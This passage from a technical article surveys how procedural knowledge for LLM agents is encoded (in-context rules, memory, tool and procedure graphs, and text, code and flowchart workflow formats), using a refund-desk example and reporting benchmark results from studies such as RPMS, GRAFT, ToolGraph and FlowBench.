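2. Domain rules give the usual procedure for a type of task, such as find the object, take it, go to the tool, use the tool, then deliver the object.
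3. Environment rules give the exact preconditions and effects of each action, especially those a model would probably guess wrong.

A small program tracks the agent's "belief state", which records where the agent is, what it is holding, which containers are open, and where it last saw each object. The program updates these entries by matching patterns in the environment's replies, without calling an LLM. Rules can refer to these entries. For example, to heat an object, the agent must be at the microwave and holding the object. At each step, the harness adds the belief state and the relevant rules to the prompt. Together with any remembered episodes, they take up about 800 to 1,200 tokens.

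The refund desk's three rules fit this format as a precondition of one action:

issue_refund(order, amount) requires: order found AND days since delivery ≤ 30 AND (amount ≤ 200 OR approval = yes)

The belief state would hold the order, its price, its delivery date and the manager's answer, all taken from tool results. The coffee machine's entry would show a price of $240 and no approval, so the refund would clearly break the rule.

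Yuan and colleagues gave agents one attempt at each of the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks. RPMS raised success from 35.8% to 59.7% with Llama 3.1 8B, from 72.4% to 88.1% with the 70B version, and from 86.6% to 98.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is notable because the KnowAgent results had suggested that stronger models need rules less. On ScienceWorld, RPMS raised GPT-4's average score from 44.9 to 54.0 out of 100.

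RPMS also changed how the 8B agent failed. Without rules or memory, all 86 failed runs used up the 50 steps. With rules alone, 27 failed runs used up the steps and 39 ended early after a wrong action. That tradeoff is acceptable in a simulated kitchen, but for an agent that handles refunds, a wrong payment is worse than an unresolved conversation.

### When rules and remembered episodes conflict

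RPMS also has a memory of earlier episodes. While practising on the 140 seen tasks, the agent stored 233 entries: 64 successful sequences of actions, 157 lessons from failures and 12 confirmed descriptions of actions. A remembered success can be bad advice when the situation differs, so the harness drops entries recorded with an object in hand when the agent's hand is empty, and entries recorded with an empty hand when it is holding something. It then deletes entries that directly contradict a rule and attaches a warning to those that might.

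To separate the two effects, the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B with and without each source of knowledge. The table shows how many tasks the model solved, overall and for three of the six task types.

| Knowledge | All (134) | Place an object (24) | Look at an object under a lamp (18) | Cool an object (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Memory only | 55 | 17 | 2 | 11 |
| Rules only | 68 | 18 | 6 | 13 |
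| Both, rules first | 80 | 19 | 12 | 10 |

Rules account for most of the gain. Adding them made 36 previously failed tasks succeed and 16 previously successful tasks fail (p = 0.008). Memory alone doubled success at placing objects but nearly eliminated success at looking at them. An agent with both rules and memory, but no way to resolve conflicts, solved only 64 tasks, fewer than with rules alone.

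The score of 80 makes the benefit of adding memory to rules look more certain than it is. Yuan and colleagues ran significance tests only on a version that attached warnings but deleted nothing. That version solved 28 tasks that rules alone failed and failed 25 that rules alone solved, a difference that could easily be chance. The 80 is also the best score among four ways of handling conflicts, all tested on the same 134 tasks, so it probably overstates the method's performance a little.

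Giving rules priority over memory works only if the rules are right. In ALFWorld, the KnowAgent rules from Zhu and colleagues require the agent to put an object in or on something before the Heat action, while the RPMS rules require it to keep holding the object, because the heat command does everything in one step. In a run that Yuan and colleagues print in full, the environment accepts the command from an agent that is holding the apple, so the KnowAgent rule appears to be wrong. KnowAgent still improved on its baselines, perhaps because the example runs in its prompt showed a sequence that worked. But a system that gave this rule priority over memory would delete correct memories of how to heat things.

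The risk is greater when the agent infers the rules from its own experience. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that stored past episodes, rules inferred from them, or both. The figures below are average success rates over ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. In the last column, the agent stored only episodes, wrote task-specific guidance when it seemed useful, and then discarded it.

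| Model | No memory | Episodes | Inferred rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5% | 59.6% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.4% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

For Llama-4-Scout, storing both inferred rules and episodes was worse than storing either alone and barely better than having no memory. For Gemma-4-31B, storing both was better than storing either alone, so combining them isn't always harmful. Inferred rules alone did worse than episodes alone on all three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty rule affects later runs, from which the agent infers the same faulty rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

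These results support giving priority to a rule that a person has checked, such as the $200 limit, but not to a statement just because it is written as a rule.

### What rules in the context cannot do

A transition table covers the names of actions but not their arguments. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent was asked how many songs a songwriter had written, and the question mentioned a singer who had recorded some of them. The agent searched for the songwriter and found the answer, over 300, but then searched for the singer and submitted the singer's name. The table allowed every step of this path, which was two searches and a Finish. Similarly, an agent at the refund desk could look up order A-1182 and then refund A-1183 without violating the table.

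Preconditions such as those in RPMS cover some of this, because they can compare an argument with the tracked state. They can't help when the tracked state is wrong, or when the right value depends on understanding what the customer wants.

The model can also ignore a rule it has just read. In the printed RPMS run, the prompt includes a rule to check open surfaces before closed containers, but the agent first tries to open the fridge, which it hasn't walked to. The environment answers "Nothing happens". According to another rule in the prompt, this reply means a precondition is unmet, but the agent decides that the fridge must already be open and tries to take an apple from it. It later recovers and finishes in ten steps.

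Long runs make this worse. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that several models obeyed prohibitions less as a conversation grew, but kept following instructions to include something. Many harnesses also replace a history with a summary when it becomes too long, and *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how a standing rule can be missing from that summary. A harness can guard against both problems by reinserting the rules at each step, as RPMS does.

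Even when a rule is repeated, the model still decides whether to follow it. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses remembered successes to guide the overall plan, but turns the rules about which actions are possible into code that checks each action before the harness executes it.

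## Graphs of tools, tasks and domain facts

A list of transition rules is a graph in which each action is a node, linked to every action that may follow it. Storing the rules as a graph adds little at a refund desk with three tools, but it helps a company with hundreds, because a program can look up one node and follow its links without loading the rest into the model's context. Researchers use "graph" for several different kinds of knowledge, and a graph built for one purpose can leave out what an agent needs for another.

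### Facts, tools and procedures

A knowledge graph stores facts about a subject. The shop's graph might link "coffee machine" to "kitchen appliance", and "kitchen appliance" to "two-year warranty", so an agent that follows both links learns how long the customer's machine is covered. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (Bei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that pick out the things a question mentions and collect the facts a few links away. One such system, KG-Agent, gives a small model tools for exploring a knowledge graph step by step, and it has outperformed larger models at answering questions, according to *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The agent explores the graph as ReAct explored Wikipedia, and the graph contains no guidance on which action should come next.

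A tool dependency graph does hold such guidance. Its nodes are tools, and a link from one tool to another usually means that the first returns something the second needs. At the refund desk, find_order links to both request_approval and issue_refund because it returns the order number and price that they take as arguments. A program that draws links only by matching outputs to inputs would draw none between request_approval and issue_refund, because the manager's "yes" isn't an argument of issue_refund. The graph would therefore be missing rule 3. *EnvFactory* (2026) tries to fill such gaps by asking an LLM to add links to a finished graph, based partly on whether a sensible user would run one tool after the other.

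A procedure graph has steps as nodes and conditions on its links. For the refund desk it would look like this:

- find_order → closing message, if delivery was more than 30 days ago
- find_order → issue_refund, if delivery was within 30 days and the price is at most $200
- find_order → request_approval, if delivery was within 30 days and the price is above $200
- request_approval → issue_refund, if the manager says yes
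- request_approval → closing message, if the manager says no
- issue_refund → closing message

This graph contains all three of the shop's rules. A flowchart written out as text is the same kind of graph. *SOPRAG* (2026) builds three separate graphs from a factory's procedure manuals: one of equipment and alarms, one of causes and effects, and one of steps. An LLM then decides which graphs to favour for each question.

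### Turning a graph into a plan

The simplest way to use a graph is to write part of it into the context and let the LLM plan from it. *HyperAgent* (2026) does this with a selected part of a tool graph, listing each tool with its inputs, outputs and the links between them. The LLM then writes a plan as a second graph, whose nodes are sub-tasks.

The harness first has to choose which part of the graph to show. It can compare the customer's request with each tool's description, but "I want my money back" resembles issue_refund far more than find_order. Personalized PageRank corrects for this by modeling a random walk that starts at the best-matching tools, follows links and occasionally jumps back to the start. It ranks tools by how often the walk visits them, so a tool can rank high because it is well connected to a relevant one.

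A system can also search the graph for a path from what the agent already has to what the user wants. ControlLLM (2023) searched a graph of tools and resources for a chain that would carry out each sub-task. A common method is beam search, which extends several partial paths at once and keeps the best few, often with an LLM scoring each extension. Scoring with an LLM takes many calls, which is one reason researchers trained small networks to do it.

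### Graph networks as planners in 2024

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Learning Improve Planning in LLM-based Agents?*, worked with graphs in which each node was a predefined task, such as "translation" or "pose detection". The LLM broke a user's request into steps, and a graph neural network matched each step to a node. Such a network represents each node by a list of numbers and mixes in the numbers of its neighbours, so a node's representation reflects its place in the graph. For step i, the method picks

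vᵢ = the node v in N(vᵢ₋₁) with the largest ⟨h_v, xᵢ⟩

where xᵢ represents the text of the step, h_v represents the node, ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product (a measure of similarity), and N(vᵢ₋₁) is the set of nodes linked to the previous choice. The simplest version needs no training. A trained version learns from requests paired with correct plans, which takes about three minutes.

The researchers also offered a theoretical reason why LLMs struggle with such graphs. Suppose a model learns by predicting the next node in example paths, including a–b–c and b–c–d. A person asked for a path from a to d would join the two. Under the researchers' assumptions, a model that has never seen a path from a to d can give any answer, because it has learned only how often each node followed another on the way to a given goal.

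Gains depended on the model and the size of the graph. On a graph of 23 AI tasks, the trained network raised the share of fully correct plans from 8.7% to 20.1% for the open model Vicuna-13B, but only from 33.7% to 34.1% for GPT-4-turbo. The table shows the same measure on a graph of 260 tasks, with one worked example in the prompt.

| Model | LLM alone | Beam search | Network, untrained | Network, trained |
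|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 26.3% | 33.5% | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25.0% | 26.3% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 28.2% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 37.2% |

These tests compared written plans with reference plans without executing anything. People also had to build the graphs by hand, which Wu and colleagues name as a limitation.

### GRAFT: learning the graph during training

Restricting each choice to linked nodes guarantees a legal path, but the path may still be wrong. In *GRAFT*, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured both legality and correctness on four sets of tasks with three open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 2024 graph network made only legal transitions in every test, but it reproduced the full correct tool sequence in 6% to 38% of cases.

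GRAFT puts the graph into the model itself. Each tool becomes a single special token, a new "word" in the model's vocabulary, and training then has four stages:

1. The model learns to produce the right tool token for a described sub-task.
2. It reads random legal paths through the graph and learns to tell each tool's true successors from other tools, including those whose link runs the opposite way.
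3. It learns to write the full sequence of tools for a user's request.
4. It writes its own sequences, mistakes included, while a frozen copy that has seen the sub-tasks and the correct answer shows which token it would have preferred at each point. This teaches the model to recover after a wrong choice.

After training, the model needs only the user's request in its context, not a tool list or graph. It cannot invent a tool because it can output only tool tokens.

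The seven baselines included direct prompting, beam search, the whole graph as text, the 2024 network and ToolGen, which also uses a token per tool but ignores the links. GRAFT got the most sequences exactly right in all 12 combinations of model and task set, beating the next best method by 2.4 to 8.8 points. With Llama-3.2-3B on the 260-task graph, it got 65.2% right, compared with 58.6% for ToolGen, 16.8% for the 2024 network and 5.2% for the graph as text.

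The links contributed little to the advantage over prompting. ToolGen, which doesn't use them, came second in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and removing stage 2 from GRAFT lowered its score by only about 2 points on each of two task sets. Most of the advantage seems to come from training on correct plans. GRAFT also writes its whole plan before any tool runs, so it can't change the plan if a manager says no. Adding a tool would require a new token and more training.

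### ToolGraph: calculating the value of an action

A different approach keeps the model unchanged and uses the graph to estimate how good each possible action is. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) tests whether these estimates work better than retrieving tools from the same graph. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the expected future value of taking an action in a given situation.

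Researchers from Amazon and Princeton linked tools in two ways. They matched one tool's outputs to another's required inputs, and they ran experiments. In each experiment, an LLM wrote a test request, the system tried it with and without the supposed first tool, and another LLM judged how much that tool had helped. The researchers gave each link a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The calculation describes the agent's situation as the set e of named pieces of data it holds, such as an order number. A tool a is callable when e contains all its required inputs, and a successful call adds its outputs Oₐ to the set. The goal is a tool that would satisfy the request. A situation in which that tool is callable has the value V = +1, and a dead end has V = −1. Everything in between follows from

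Q(e, a) = γ [pₐ · V(e ∪ Oₐ) + (1 − pₐ) · V(e)]  and  V(e) = the largest Q(e, a) over callable tools

Here pₐ is the chance that the call succeeds. The researchers take it from the strongest link into a, or set it to 0.5 if a has no incoming links. The discount γ, 0.95 in the experiments, makes longer routes worth less. A program starts with rough values and applies the two formulas repeatedly until the values stop changing (the fixed point). The formulas here omit a further penalty for weak links.

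In the coffee machine case, the goal tool is issue_refund, which needs an order number and an amount. Only find_order is callable at first, and no tool leads to it, so its chance of success is 0.5. Success makes issue_refund callable, with value 1, and failure leaves the agent where it was. This gives Q = 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × Q), or about 0.90. The agent would correctly call find_order first, but the formula gives the same 0.90 to a call with the wrong order number. It also counts the goal as reached as soon as issue_refund is callable, so the calculation leaves out the $200 rule.

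The study compared this exact calculation with two other estimators, a graph neural network trained to imitate it and an LLM (Gemma 4 31B). For each proposed call, the LLM read the conversation, the call's full arguments, the policy, the evidence from the graph and the exact calculation's result, then scored the call from 0 to 10. The agent proposed four actions at each step and received the scores as advice it could ignore.

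The tests used three agents (Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V3.2) on 214 tasks from ToolComp, which requires chains of tool calls, and 100 tasks from τ²-bench. The table shows average success over the six combinations of agent and benchmark.

| Advice to the agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| Tools whose descriptions resemble the request | 60.9% |
| Tools ranked by PageRank on the graph | 62.7% |
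| Exact calculation on the graph | 59.9% |
| Network trained to imitate the calculation | 58.0% |
| LLM scorer with graph evidence | 71.0% |

The LLM scorer beat PageRank in all six settings, by 5.6 to 16.0 points (8.3 on average). The exact calculation beat it in three settings, but lost by 12.5 and 7.4 points in two of the others.

The exact calculation did worse than PageRank because, according to the researchers, it favours actions that unlock many kinds of data, whether or not the request needs them, and each further step along a path compounds this bias. Neither method takes arguments into account, so that can't explain the difference. The LLM scorer can correct for the bias because it reads the request. It can also reject a call that has the right tool but the wrong order number.

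The result is weaker evidence for the graph than it looks, because the study did not test the same LLM scorer without the graph. The gain could come largely from having a second model check each action against the policy. The nearest control is Reflexion, which averaged 64.3%. It uses the same Gemma model to give the agent feedback without a graph, but it gave only one round of feedback, while the scorer rated every candidate five times. Gemma is also a stronger model than Ministral, the agent with the largest single gain. The study ran each setting once, and two runs of the same configuration differed by up to 2.5 points for a single agent.

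PageRank alone did not beat giving no advice, perhaps because every agent could already see all the tools (11 in ToolComp and 43 in the largest τ²-bench domain).

### Procedural Graphs: links that carry advice

A tool link records only that one call can follow another. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, attach three short texts to each link: a condition that says when it applies, guidance on how to proceed, and pitfalls to avoid. The link from request_approval to issue_refund might read:

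- Condition: the manager has said yes.
- Guidance: refund the approved amount to the same order.
- Pitfalls: do not ask for approval again while a request is pending.

At each step, the harness finds the node that matches the agent's latest action and extracts the links up to two steps ahead. A second LLM call turns these links into advice for the current situation. The agent reads the advice before it acts but doesn't have to follow it.

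Lu and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks with Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same model acted as the agent, wrote the advice and revised the graph by comparing successful and failed runs on training tasks. The method ranked first or joint first in 21 of 24 settings, against a plain agent and six ways of storing past experience, including KnowAgent's text rules. On τ-bench it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 72.2% to 80.0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 31.3% to 44.3%. KnowAgent's rules lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate to 64.3% and raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's to 38.3%. On HotpotQA the differences were around one point either way. Single comparisons are uncertain because the τ-bench test had only 115 tasks, so the consistency across settings is better evidence.

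Showing the agent more of the graph could lower its success rate. On a set of ALFWorld tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 72.6% with no graph and 70.3% with the whole graph pasted into its context. When the second LLM call wrote advice for it, the agent solved 54.5% if the advice was based on the whole graph and 81.5% if it was based only on the nearby links. Using advice from the nearby links took 55% more tokens than using no graph.

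A bad graph hurt performance more than a large one. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation, an expert's hand-written graph cut success from 87.5% to 58.9%. One round of revision by an LLM lowered it further to 53.6%. Repeated revisions, each kept only if it didn't lower the score on separate validation tasks, raised success to 92.9%. Graphs that people had written in the same way helped on HotpotQA, so an expert's confidence in a graph can't replace testing the agent with and without it.

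### Joining the tool graph to company documents

A tool graph omits documents, where most of a company's procedures are written. Liu, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging Tool Dependencies and Domain Knowledge*, built one graph from tool definitions and another from documents, then merged them. For each request, they retrieved the most similar tools and documents, ran PageRank starting from those, and had an LLM write an example plan from the part of the graph this selected. The examples were meant to guide a business assistant on similar requests.

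GPT-4o's plans matched the reference in 77% of cases with PageRank and 68% without it. In one example, a similarity search missed the BacklogCheck tool because other inventory tools matched the request better, while PageRank found it through its links. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers simulated company documents with pages from a web search, compared results with and without PageRank on only one model, and did not execute the plans.

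The 9-point gain contrasts with PageRank's failure to beat an unaided agent in the ToolGraph study. The number of tools is one likely reason, because a graph helps most with finding tools that the agent might not otherwise see. *In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives clearer evidence of this. GPT-4o mini had to name the tool that supplies a missing argument, choosing from five candidates that a search had picked out of 457 tools. It was right 57.3% of the time when the search used only tool descriptions and 82.8% when it also used links that experts had checked.

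On τ-bench, where the agent sees every tool, Lee and colleagues added a note to each argument's description naming the tools that could supply it. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50% to 60% on the 50 airline tasks and from 60.9% to 62.6% in retail. In one airline run without the notes, the agent entered the flight's departure date as a passenger's date of birth. With them, it looked up the customer's profile first. Many τ-bench failures are wrong decisions or half-finished requests, which these notes can't fix.

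### Missing links and wrong links

If a planner may move only along links, a missing link makes the right tool unreachable, and a wrong link lets in a pointless or impossible step. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in a related task, where an agent made linked decisions, such as choosing a supplier and then approving the spending. When a fact changed, the agent used a graph to find which decisions to review. On a sample of 30 workflows, GPT-6.1 Sol got every decision right 70.8% of the time. Deleting about 30% of the links reduced that rate to zero. Adding false links left the rate at 71.7%, but the model had to review 9.1 decisions per change instead of 5.4. GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern.

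The test is strict, because one wrong decision fails the whole set, and the false links all pointed to one harmless field. Still, the result suggests that a builder who is unsure about a link should usually keep it, at least when the graph is used only to suggest what to look at. Similarly, in the ToolGraph study, discarding links with confidence below 0.9 removed more than half of the links and lowered success by 2.5 points.

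Missing links are also hard to notice. In Retinraj's tests, an agent that found supplier A eligible often never looked at suppliers B and C, so a graph built from what it had read contained only A. The first plan was still correct, so the gap mattered only when A dropped out. Giving the graph builder a list of all records, without their contents, fixed this for GPT-6.1 Sol, which then matched the accuracy of rereading everything. Luna still fell short, at 84.8% against 99.6%.

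LLMs both miss real links and add false ones when they build graphs from documentation. Lee and colleagues asked models to sort pairs of an output and an input into reliable links, conditional links and non-links. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions got 42% to 70% right, where guessing would give 33%. A model trained on one collection of tools and tested on another missed 46% of the reliable links between different apps in one test, and in the other it classed 48% of the non-links within a subject area as reliable. Liu, Dong and Zhang report much higher figures for GPT-4o, which found 80.5% of the true links and was right about 90.7% of the links it proposed, but the tests aren't comparable because Lee and colleagues scored individual arguments and had already removed the easy non-links.

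Extracting a procedure graph from a manual has a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement* (2026) reports that an LLM's first draft often contains structural errors where the text leaves a condition implicit or describes alternative or parallel steps. Its method therefore adds rounds of feedback and correction.

### Links that hold only for some values

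Many links between tools hold only in some cases. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a tool returns the text of a note, and another sends an email. The note can supply the recipient if it contains an email address, but usually it doesn't. The two developers who labelled the pairs called such links conditional, and these made up 17,231 of the 32,854 links they accepted in the larger collection. They rejected links that work but make no sense, such as finding your own email address by searching your friends.

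*ParaAgent* (2026) separates "hard" links, where a tool needs another's output, from "soft" ones, where the order may depend on the task and the values involved. About 71% of its links are soft. A planner that treats soft links as requirements adds needless steps, but ignoring them discards advice that is often right. Neither type of link can express the $200 limit, nor can KnowAgent's transition rules. That condition has to be attached to the link, as in a procedure graph, or handled by a model or program that has access to the actual arguments.

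### What building the graph costs

The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of tools. ParaAgent's graph covers 50,011 tools and took about 3.4 million judgments of pairs. Three LLMs voted on each pair, and a fourth broke ties. The graph has 147,503 links, but about a third of the tools have none. *GOAT* (2025) tests links by running one tool and checking whether its output fits the next. Testing every pair this way would be impractical, so simpler filters first remove the clearly incompatible ones.

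Human labelling is more reliable but doesn't scale. Lee and colleagues' larger collection had about 1.9 million output-input pairs. Automatic filters cut these to 48,757, and the two developers labelled each one. They disagreed on about a fifth and settled those cases by discussion.

Building ToolGraph's graph of 146 tools for τ²-bench took 8,256 LLM calls and an estimated 8.8 million tokens. That is 88,000 tokens for each of the 100 test tasks, on top of the about 155,000 used to run each task. A company handling far more requests would use fewer build tokens per request, but it would also have to update the graph as its tools change, and adding one tool takes about 84 calls.

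## The same workflow written as text, code or flowchart

Unlike a graph of hundreds of tools, the workflow for one job often fits in the context, so the model can simply read all of it. Someone still has to choose how to write it down. Here is the refund desk's workflow in prose:

> When a customer asks for a refund, look up the order with find_order. If delivery was more than 30 days ago, refuse. If the price is above $200, call request_approval, and refuse if the manager says no. Otherwise, pay back the price with issue_refund. Tell the customer the outcome.

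The same workflow in Python-style pseudocode, which the model reads and nothing executes:

```
def handle_refund(order_number):
    order = find_order(order_number)
    if days_since(order.delivery_date) > 30:
        return refuse("The 30 days have passed.")
    if order.price > 200:
        if request_approval(order_number, order.price) == "no":
            return refuse("The manager did not approve.")
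    issue_refund(order_number, order.price)
    return confirm("Refund paid.")
```

And as a flowchart in Mermaid, a markup language that software can turn into a diagram:

```
flowchart TD
    A[Call find_order] -->|Delivered over 30 days ago| D[Refuse and explain]
    A -->|Within 30 days, $200 or less| C[Call issue_refund]
    A -->|Within 30 days, above $200| B[Call request_approval]
    B -->|Manager says yes| C
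    B -->|Manager says no| D
    C --> E[Confirm the refund]
```

The prose is easy to write, but "otherwise" is ambiguous. It should mean "unless one of these reasons to refuse applies", but an agent could read it as "if the price is $200 or less", and then it would have no instruction to pay an approved refund for the coffee machine. The code's indentation removes this ambiguity, but days_since, refuse and confirm aren't tools, and an agent might try to call them. The flowchart has a separate arrow for each case but leaves out the amount to refund.

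### How FlowBench compared the formats

FlowBench tests whether such differences matter. Its 51 scenarios cover 22 job roles in 6 domains, including customer service and office automation. Xiao and colleagues first wrote each workflow as a text document, using sources such as WikiHow. GPT-4 converted the text into pseudocode and Mermaid, and people checked that the content still matched. Annotators worked with GPT-4 to write 536 reference conversations (5,313 turns) in which the agent follows the workflow.

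In 335 of the conversations the scenario is known, so the agent receives only the workflow it needs. In the other 201, it receives the workflows for all of its role's scenarios and must work out which one applies.

Each agent takes a turn-level test and a session-level test. In the first, the agent reads a reference conversation up to some point and produces the next action. The main score is F1, which combines the share of the agent's tool calls that are correct with the share of the expected calls that it makes. A call counts only if the tool and all required arguments are right. In the second, the agent handles a whole conversation with GPT-4 playing the customer, and GPT-4-Turbo judges whether the agent met all of the customer's goals.

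The table shows session success and turn-level F1, averaged over three runs. The agents without a workflow still had the tool definitions.

| Model | Measure | No workflow | Text | Code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Success, scenario known | 35.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | Success, scenario unknown | 34.2% | 40.9% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | Turn-level F1, scenario known | 66.3 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 75.5 |
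| GPT-4-Turbo | Success, scenario known | 31.9% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Success, scenario unknown | 31.1% | 36.8% | 37.3% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Turn-level F1, scenario known | 59.1 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Success, scenario known | 29.8% | 37.0% | 31.3% | 34.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Success, scenario unknown | 22.4% | 25.2% | 24.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Turn-level F1, scenario known | 55.0 | 59.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 |

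Every format raised session success for every model, by 1.5 to 9.6 points, but the formats differed from each other by only 1.1 to 5.7 points. With a known scenario, GPT-4o succeeded in at most about five more conversations using code than using text. Code helped GPT-3.5-Turbo least, perhaps because a weaker model has more trouble reading symbols. Xiao and colleagues recommend flowcharts as the best overall compromise, but text had the highest session success in four of the six comparisons.

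Flowcharts led by about 6 points for each model in the turn-level test. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a flowchart helps the model find its current place in the procedure. Most of the lead disappeared in full conversations with a known scenario, where GPT-4o's F1 for tool calls was 78.3 with a flowchart and 77.2 with text. This session-level test is less strict about timing, since it counts an expected call wherever it appears in the conversation.

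No format did much to stop agents from skipping steps. GPT-4-Turbo classified its own failed sessions by cause, and the share it assigned to each cause implies that missing steps caused about 35% of all sessions to fail without a workflow and 31% to 36% with one. Steps in the wrong order were rare, accounting for 4.5% of failures without a workflow and 0.9% with a flowchart.

### Removing tool descriptions and combining formats

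Xiao and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo without a workflow after removing the descriptions of the tools and their arguments, leaving only the names. Its success rate fell from 31.9% to 28.9% in sessions with a known scenario. With an unknown scenario, it fell from 31.1% to 25.3%, and F1 for tool calls fell from 45.2 to 31.7. Descriptions seem to matter more when the agent has more tools to choose from. The experiment didn't include agents with a workflow, so it doesn't show whether a workflow can make up for poor descriptions. It might, since many of the workflows name the tool to call at each step and explain what to check in its result.

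GPT-4-Turbo scored highest when given all three formats at once, with 45.3% in a known scenario and 43.4% in an unknown one, each about 4 points above the best single format. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the formats complement each other. Repetition could also explain the gain, because no control gave the model the text version three times.

Repetition can also do harm. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the more often a skill repeats the pattern for an action, the more a model favours that action, even when the situation hasn't changed. Presenting the same procedure visually greatly weakened this effect, and agents with visual skills completed more tasks overall.

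### Limits of the FlowBench results

Some of the advantage of having a workflow comes from how the test was made. Annotators wrote the reference conversations from the workflows, so an agent without one loses points for missing steps it couldn't have known about. That is fair for a rule like the $200 limit, but less fair when a different order of steps would have served the customer equally well.

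The session scores also depend on two LLMs. GPT-4 plays the customer and may be more cooperative than a real person. GPT-4-Turbo judges each session against the text version of the workflow, whichever version the agent had. It is instructed to check whether the agent met the customer's goals with the right calls, with no mention of their order, so the success rate doesn't measure compliance with the workflow.

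The three versions also don't always contain the same knowledge. In Xiao and colleagues' flight-booking example, the text and the flowchart use the real tool names, checkAvailability and reserveFlight. The code renames them check_availability and reserve_flight and defines them with invented contents, so that one always reports a free seat. After a failed booking, the agent retries the booking in the text version but goes back to asking for the flight number in the code version. Some of the code's weaker results may therefore come from the conversion rather than the format.

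In *FlowAgent*, a second research group (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested the same formats and got a different ranking. They reused FlowBench's prompts with GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2-72B on three other sets of customer conversations. The table shows session success.

| Model | Conversations | Text | Code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | In-house | 62.5% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | STAR | 40.2% | 38.3% | 33.4% |
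| GPT-4o | SGD | 34.6% | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | In-house | 40.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | STAR | 16.7% | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | SGD | 13.5% | 15.8% | 28.8% |

Text was best for GPT-4o on all three sets, and code was never best. For Qwen2-72B, the flowchart ranged from 15 points ahead of text to 7 points behind it. The in-house set has only six workflows, so one well or badly written workflow could easily shift its averages.

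The customer's behaviour affected success far more than the format did. When simulated customers changed their minds, skipped ahead or dodged questions, GPT-4o's success rate on the in-house set fell to 16–18% with every format.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated FlowBench's three-way comparison on models from 2025 and 2026. Related studies suggest that strong models are less sensitive to notation. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, had 11 models write queries from database descriptions in four formats. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON, a compact format designed for LLMs. These differences were not statistically significant.

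Individual models varied more. The gap between the best and worst format was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 12.2 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20.1 for the open model Llama 4 Maverick. Database descriptions state facts rather than procedures, so the result may not carry over to workflows with branches and conditions.

Compact formats don't always reduce token use either. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but agents used 38% more tokens with them, partly because some agents searched the files for patterns from more familiar formats. In the worst case, Haiku needed 16 searches for a query that took 3 with YAML. *FlowMind* (2026) cites familiarity as a reason to write workflows as sequences of tool calls, because developers already train models to produce those.

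*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a newer model can follow a large flowchart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a 55-node insurance procedure as structured text, with every node, link and condition, and failed in 5% of 200 simulated conversations. The study compared this with a program that runs the flowchart and tested no other way of writing the procedure, so the result doesn't show which format works best.

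Rewriting a workflow within one format can change success rates more than switching formats did in FlowBench. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given a workflow's original text with agents given a version that an LLM-based tool had rewritten as a clearer skill document. Across 11 domains, the rewrite raised average success from 62% to 66% for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 60% to 76% for Qwen3-235B, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 46%. Some domains changed much more than the average. On video annotation, the rewrite raised Qwen3-235B's success from 32% to 86% but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 72% to 34%. Developers therefore can't assume that a clearer document will help, or that a version tested on one model will suit another.

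### Exact commands matter more than pseudocode

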